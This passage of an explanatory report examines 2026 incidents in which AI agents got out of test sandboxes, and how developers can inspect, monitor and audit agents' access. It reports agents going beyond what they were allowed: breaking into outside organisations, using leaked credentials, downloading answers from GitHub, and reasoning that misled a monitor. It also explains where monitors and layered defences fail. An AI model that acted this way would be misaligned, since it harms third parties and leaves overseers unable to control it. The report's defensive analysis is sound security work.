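METR has also searched its own evaluations. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that it had completed "an initial scan" and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The words "initial" and "currently" make clear that METR is claiming only that nobody has seen an incident. METR did not state how many runs it had searched or how it had chosen them, but it promised a more detailed update.

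### Meta and Moonshot

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of its models internet access. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it broke into another organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise.

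According to the letter, internet access "was not blocked". The model already had a connection, and the access it gained was to the other organisation. The letter also describes the model as having "gained unauthorized internet access", which wrongly suggests that it had lacked internet access before.

Irregular was involved in both companies' incidents, which is another reason not to treat such cases as independent. Two developers held the same mistaken belief about tests from the same supplier, so a third developer that used Irregular would have had good reason to check its own tests, even if its records showed no sign of a problem. Anthropic has accepted some responsibility, writing that both companies could have checked the connections before testing and reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

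The case involving Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is different because the account came from Frontier Security, an American security company. It was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox based on UK AISI's software when the model found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model downloaded the test's published materials and read the answer, but did not attack anyone. Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). According to the newspaper's report, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), UK AISI responded that the test environment had been set up badly.

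The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) said Kimi K3 had broken out of the environment, and quoted Frontier Security's chief executive calling it "a very good hacking model". The incident is poor evidence of hacking ability, because downloading a public file over an open connection shows that a model will take a shortcut but little about whether it can break into anything.

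Accounts differ on why the connection was open. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) attributes it to a misconfiguration. According to 每日经济新闻, Frontier Security's researchers said the sandbox blocked most outside sites but allowed a short list, including GitHub, for maintaining software packages. If so, someone had deliberately permitted the connection for that purpose, and Kimi K3 used it for something else. "No internet access except to these sites" would have accurately described that sandbox, and anyone who knew that GitHub also held the answers could have spotted the problem before the test began.

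## Inspecting and monitoring the environment itself

Without running Kimi K3, an inspector could have found that its sandbox allowed connections to GitHub and that GitHub held the answers. An inspector could also have found the open connections in Anthropic's evaluations in advance. Inspecting an agent's environment can reveal a route that no agent has used yet, and the result does not depend on how hard an agent has tried to find one. But an inspection covers only the places the inspector thinks to check, as they were at the time.

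### What an inventory has to include

An inspector has to list every connection out of the sandbox, every service the agent may use, and every credential it could read. For each service, the inspector needs to know what it can reach, what those systems can reach, and so on until nothing new appears. For each credential, the list should record which systems accept it, what it permits there, and when it expires.

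Credentials are hard to list because people leave them in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found them in shell start-up settings, in configuration files that any user could read, and in the agents' working folders. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks advise developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

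An inspector can do part of the search with the same access as the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes checks that run inside a sandbox without special privileges. They read the environment variables, look for credential files in 12 well-known places, and query the internal addresses where cloud machines can get their own credentials. A developer could repeat such checks at the start of every run. The checks cover only the usual places, so they could miss a password in an old log.

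For the package service in the earlier example, an inventory might include these invented entries:

| What the inspector finds | Where | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A connection to the package service | Network rules | Packages, and anything else the service passes on | Until someone changes the rules |
| A download token | An environment variable | The package service, for every agent that shares the token | 90 days |
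| The machine's own cloud identity | An internal address run by the cloud provider | A storage area for test results | Renews automatically |
| An administrator's password | An old log in the service's cache | The service's settings, including where it connects | No expiry date |

An inspector who searched only the sandbox would miss the password, because it is in the service. The download token also deserves more attention than its name suggests, because OpenAI's agents used a shared credential for fetching packages to gain administrator rights.

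An inspector can list every credential available to an agent only if the agent is offline. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025, and an agent that gets online can search for these. The inspector therefore can't be confident about credentials without first finding every connection.

### Removing a secret and forbidding its use

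If a password is absent from the environment, no agent can read it there, however persistent. An inspector can check that it is absent without predicting how any agent will behave. If the password is present and the developer has only forbidden its use, the developer has to show that every agent will obey in every run.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier design of an Anthropic product in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic has since moved the credentials for outside tools into a vault, and a proxy fetches them and makes each call on Claude's behalf. For code repositories, the set-up process attaches an access token to the local copy so that Claude can send and receive code without handling the token. Anthropic writes that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox.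 Whether that is true of the repository tokens depends on where the set-up process leaves them, which an inspector could check.

An agent that doesn't hold a key can still act through a program that does. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, point out that an agent holding a key can both use it and reveal it. They propose giving the agent permission to request a narrow action, which a separate program carries out with the key. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation. Here the agent cannot take the key elsewhere, but it can still ask the program to act. The design therefore supports "the agent does not hold the key" much better than "the agent cannot affect the account". To check the second claim, the inspector has to examine which requests the program will carry out. The proxy in *Caging the Agents*, for example, limits the destination, size and frequency of requests.

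Deleting a secret leaves any copies in place. OpenAI's agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a cache. Cancelling a credential is better than deleting it, because forgotten copies are useless once systems stop accepting it.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Agents often need credentials to do their work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens that each work for a single task, so that someone who steals one has less time to use it and can do less with it. This requires extra engineering and more frequent logins.

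Figures in *Agent Authenticator* show how much expiring and cancelling credentials can help. Of 24,008 secrets found in public configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. That is still a lot of working credentials, and one may be enough to gain access. Many tools also make short-lived credentials difficult to use. Of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

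A short lifetime limits how long one credential is useful, but does not prevent an agent from getting another. If the agent can reach the system that issues tokens, it may be able to request a new one every hour. It might also find a flaw in the renewal process, as OpenAI's agents did in June.

Narrow permissions have a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that limiting a token "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that this assumption becomes less safe as Claude improves. Narrow, short-lived credentials are good evidence that stealing them would do limited damage, but weak evidence that an agent cannot obtain wider access.

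### OpenAI's plan of action

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a plan for its research systems, in which it writes that technical controls prohibit high-risk workloads from receiving "direct or transitive Internet access". This wording is much better than the July statement about "direct" access, because it also rules out reaching the internet through a package service.

There is an exception for "a cached internet-access service" that some tasks need. Other research workloads may use it to fetch live material, with approval in each case. A store of saved pages gives an agent no route to the internet unless the agent's requests cause the store to contact an outside site, in which case the route is transitive.

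An earlier OpenAI service, WebCache, shows why an inspector should check this. It gave some workloads internet content under central controls. In May, agents using WebCache found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and a small web proxy on Hugging Face's site, so they could change things on the internet as well as read them.

OpenAI's plan puts high-risk workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If each layer stops 90% of attempts and the layers fail independently, 1% of attempts get through both. But if the same administrator's credential controls both layers, stealing that credential could defeat both. To guard against this kind of attack, the plan also includes controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

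OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's network controls as designed so that a single compromise does not by itself allow unauthorised internet access. People can test that claim, but the agents in July combined several flaws.

OpenAI made some changes within days of discovering the attack. On 20 July, it required every workload in the affected environment to run in a small virtual machine, blocked all outgoing traffic at first, and deleted private links to WebCache. In the longer plan, the parts on security, monitoring and incident response have the heading "Changes made", but the text often describes work in progress.

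### Anthropic's measures and its rules for partners

Anthropic announced its own changes on 31 August. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In April it had started a company-wide security effort, including blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and retiring shared internal services. That work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

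Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations for escapes. In runs that used its sandbox software, it found no case in which a model broke out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

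- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside.
- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model under test first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The partner confirms that each exercise has a solution.
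- The prompt gives the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes outside its scope.

The rule about prompts is good because an instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong. The claim that the environment is offline can then go in the inspection record, where people can check it.

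Anthropic allows exceptions for evaluations that need the internet and will work with partners to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope.

This table gives the status of the main measures when the companies published them in late August:

| Company | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on direct or transitive internet access for high-risk workloads | In force, according to OpenAI |
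| OpenAI | Two network layers and virtual machines for high-risk workloads | In force, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | Under way |
| OpenAI | Regular automated security tests using its own models | In development |
| OpenAI | A tool to halt evaluations across the company | In development |
| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks escape attempts in internal evaluations | In use |
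| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber sandboxes | Done |
| Anthropic | Fixing the misconfigurations it found | Under way |
| Anthropic | Rules for partners that run cyber evaluations | In use |
| Anthropic | Rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 | In development |

All of these entries rely on the companies' own statements, and OpenAI's wording varied. On 18 August it wrote "We now require stronger isolation" for untrusted code, and on 26 August it wrote "We are implementing more isolated sandboxes". Both can be true, because a company can require something before every system complies. To know what agents can reach, a reader needs to know how many systems comply.

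### Why an inspection ages

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents escaped through unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI now writes, "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." (An invariant is a property that should always hold.) It says gaps appear when people make mistakes, when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, and when engineers do not realise that a change affects security.

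Small risks add up quickly. Suppose that engineers make 50 changes a day and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a route to the internet. The chance that at least one route has opened after *d* days is

1 − 0.9999^(50*d*).

This is about 3% after a week, 14% after 30 days and 84% after a year. The figures are invented, but they show why a claim based on inspection needs a date and why it makes sense to repeat inspections after important changes as well as at regular intervals.

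An environment can also become less secure while its configuration stays the same. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took full control of a machine through a Linux flaw that had recently become public. An inspector might have followed every step correctly and still approved that machine before the flaw was disclosed. A better model can also make an environment less secure by finding a flaw its predecessor missed.

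OpenAI wants AI agents to attack its own environments continuously, to check whether the protections still hold. This would shorten the time between a mistake and its discovery. But each round is still a controlled test, with the limits described earlier.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring covers the time between inspections. It supports the claim that people would notice if an agent gained access to something, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent cannot get access, because detecting access doesn't necessarily prevent it.

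For monitoring to prevent harm, the monitor has to cover the workload and detect the harmful activity, the alert has to arrive in time, and someone has to act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, monitoring works about 81% of the time. In July, OpenAI had a suitable monitor but did not run it on the evaluations involved. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

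OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole process could therefore take an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt much of the days-long Hugging Face attack, but too slow for Mythos 5's malicious package, which 15 machines installed in less than an hour.

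Anthropic's new classifier avoids this delay by blocking an action before it runs. It can therefore prevent actions as well as detect them, but only if it recognises them. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the first three incidents it disclosed. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a separate monitor that reads records afterwards, as described earlier.

Some alarms depend less on judging an agent's reasoning. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires", a category that can include fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Trying one sets off an alarm whatever the agent believes about its surroundings, though this doesn't help detect an agent that never tries one.

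Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a good reason to combine inspection and monitoring with work on the models' behaviour, although neither monitoring nor better behaviour is enough to change the claim that a model "does not have access" to the claim that it "cannot get access".

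### A proposal for checking throughout a run

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with one at Google. During an evaluation by Irregular in May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations through an unintended internet connection. The model guessed a password to get into one and used publicly exposed credentials for the other two. Google said the model stopped each time. Raftari treats this account as provisional because Google has published no technical report, and points out that the model stopped only after it had gained access.

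The paper's rule for claims about access is "Environment claims require measurement." An evaluator should verify connections, routes, credentials and outside names before and during every run. Anthropic's rules require checking the configuration only before each evaluation, although they also include continuous monitoring. The difference matters for long runs such as those in Anthropic's incidents.

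Raftari also wants developers to treat package stores and caches as security boundaries, give each run its own credentials, and enforce network limits from outside the machines an agent might control. A separate program would check each action *a*:

Allow(*a*) = [permitted action] × [approved target] × [acceptable risk] × [valid authorisation]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single failure blocks the action. Under this rule, Gemini could not have used a password it found to enter an unapproved system, even with an open internet connection. As with proofs about agent frameworks, the protection works only if every action passes through the check.

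The paper proposes scoring six parts of the defence from 0 to 1: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. The overall score could be the lowest of the six or, if failures are independent, their product. If each part scores 0.9, the lowest score is 0.9 and the product is about 0.53. The product is suitable when each part blocks a different route, because an agent needs only one gap. If all six parts blocked the same route and any one could stop the agent, the chance of stopping it would be 0.999999, again assuming independent failures. An inspector therefore has to find out which defences block the same route before counting them as layers.

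Raftari describes the framework as conceptual and untested, and proposes experiments that could count against it. In one, the agent would read in its task instructions that the environment is offline, but it would be able to reach a controlled decoy network. Ideally, the agent would notice the contradiction, stop and report it. If ordinary controls worked equally well with less overhead, that would be a reason to reject the framework's extra complexity.

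### Who could check

Companies currently do most of this checking themselves. Wijk and colleagues studied the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but did not assess the company's safeguards. METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and search training data.

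An auditor checking a claim about access would need a dated inventory, the running configuration, a record of later changes, and permission to test access routes. The auditor should choose which environments to inspect, since a company might offer only its best ones. The auditor could also plant a harmless fake credential to see whether the company's own inspection finds it.

Six US companies may soon have auditors who could inspect these environments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding". "Monitor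 model safety" could mean inspecting networks and credentials, or only reading reports about them. The auditors will be much more useful for checking claims about access if the January standards require inspection of running systems.

Government bodies could also check. The US centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department, but its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This has raised doubts about its independence. In Europe, The Next Web reported in October, citing Euronews, that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission may have little power to check the companies' answers.

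### What isolation costs

The simplest way to support the claim "cannot reach the internet" is to remove every connection, but many agents need software packages, data and tools from outside. OpenAI reports that its new security work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many workloads were still paused, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI later reported that the largest training run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

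Asking people to approve each request is easier to set up, but Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue and of users granting more access than a task needs. Raftari acknowledges that strict controls can also make a cybersecurity test less realistic.

Isolation can create a safety problem. Agents in several of the incidents began looking for a way out because they could not get something their task required. A developer who removes a connection should therefore make sure the agent can still finish its work, for example by loading a fixed set of approved packages into the sandbox beforehand. If the agent needs another package, it should be able to report this and stop.
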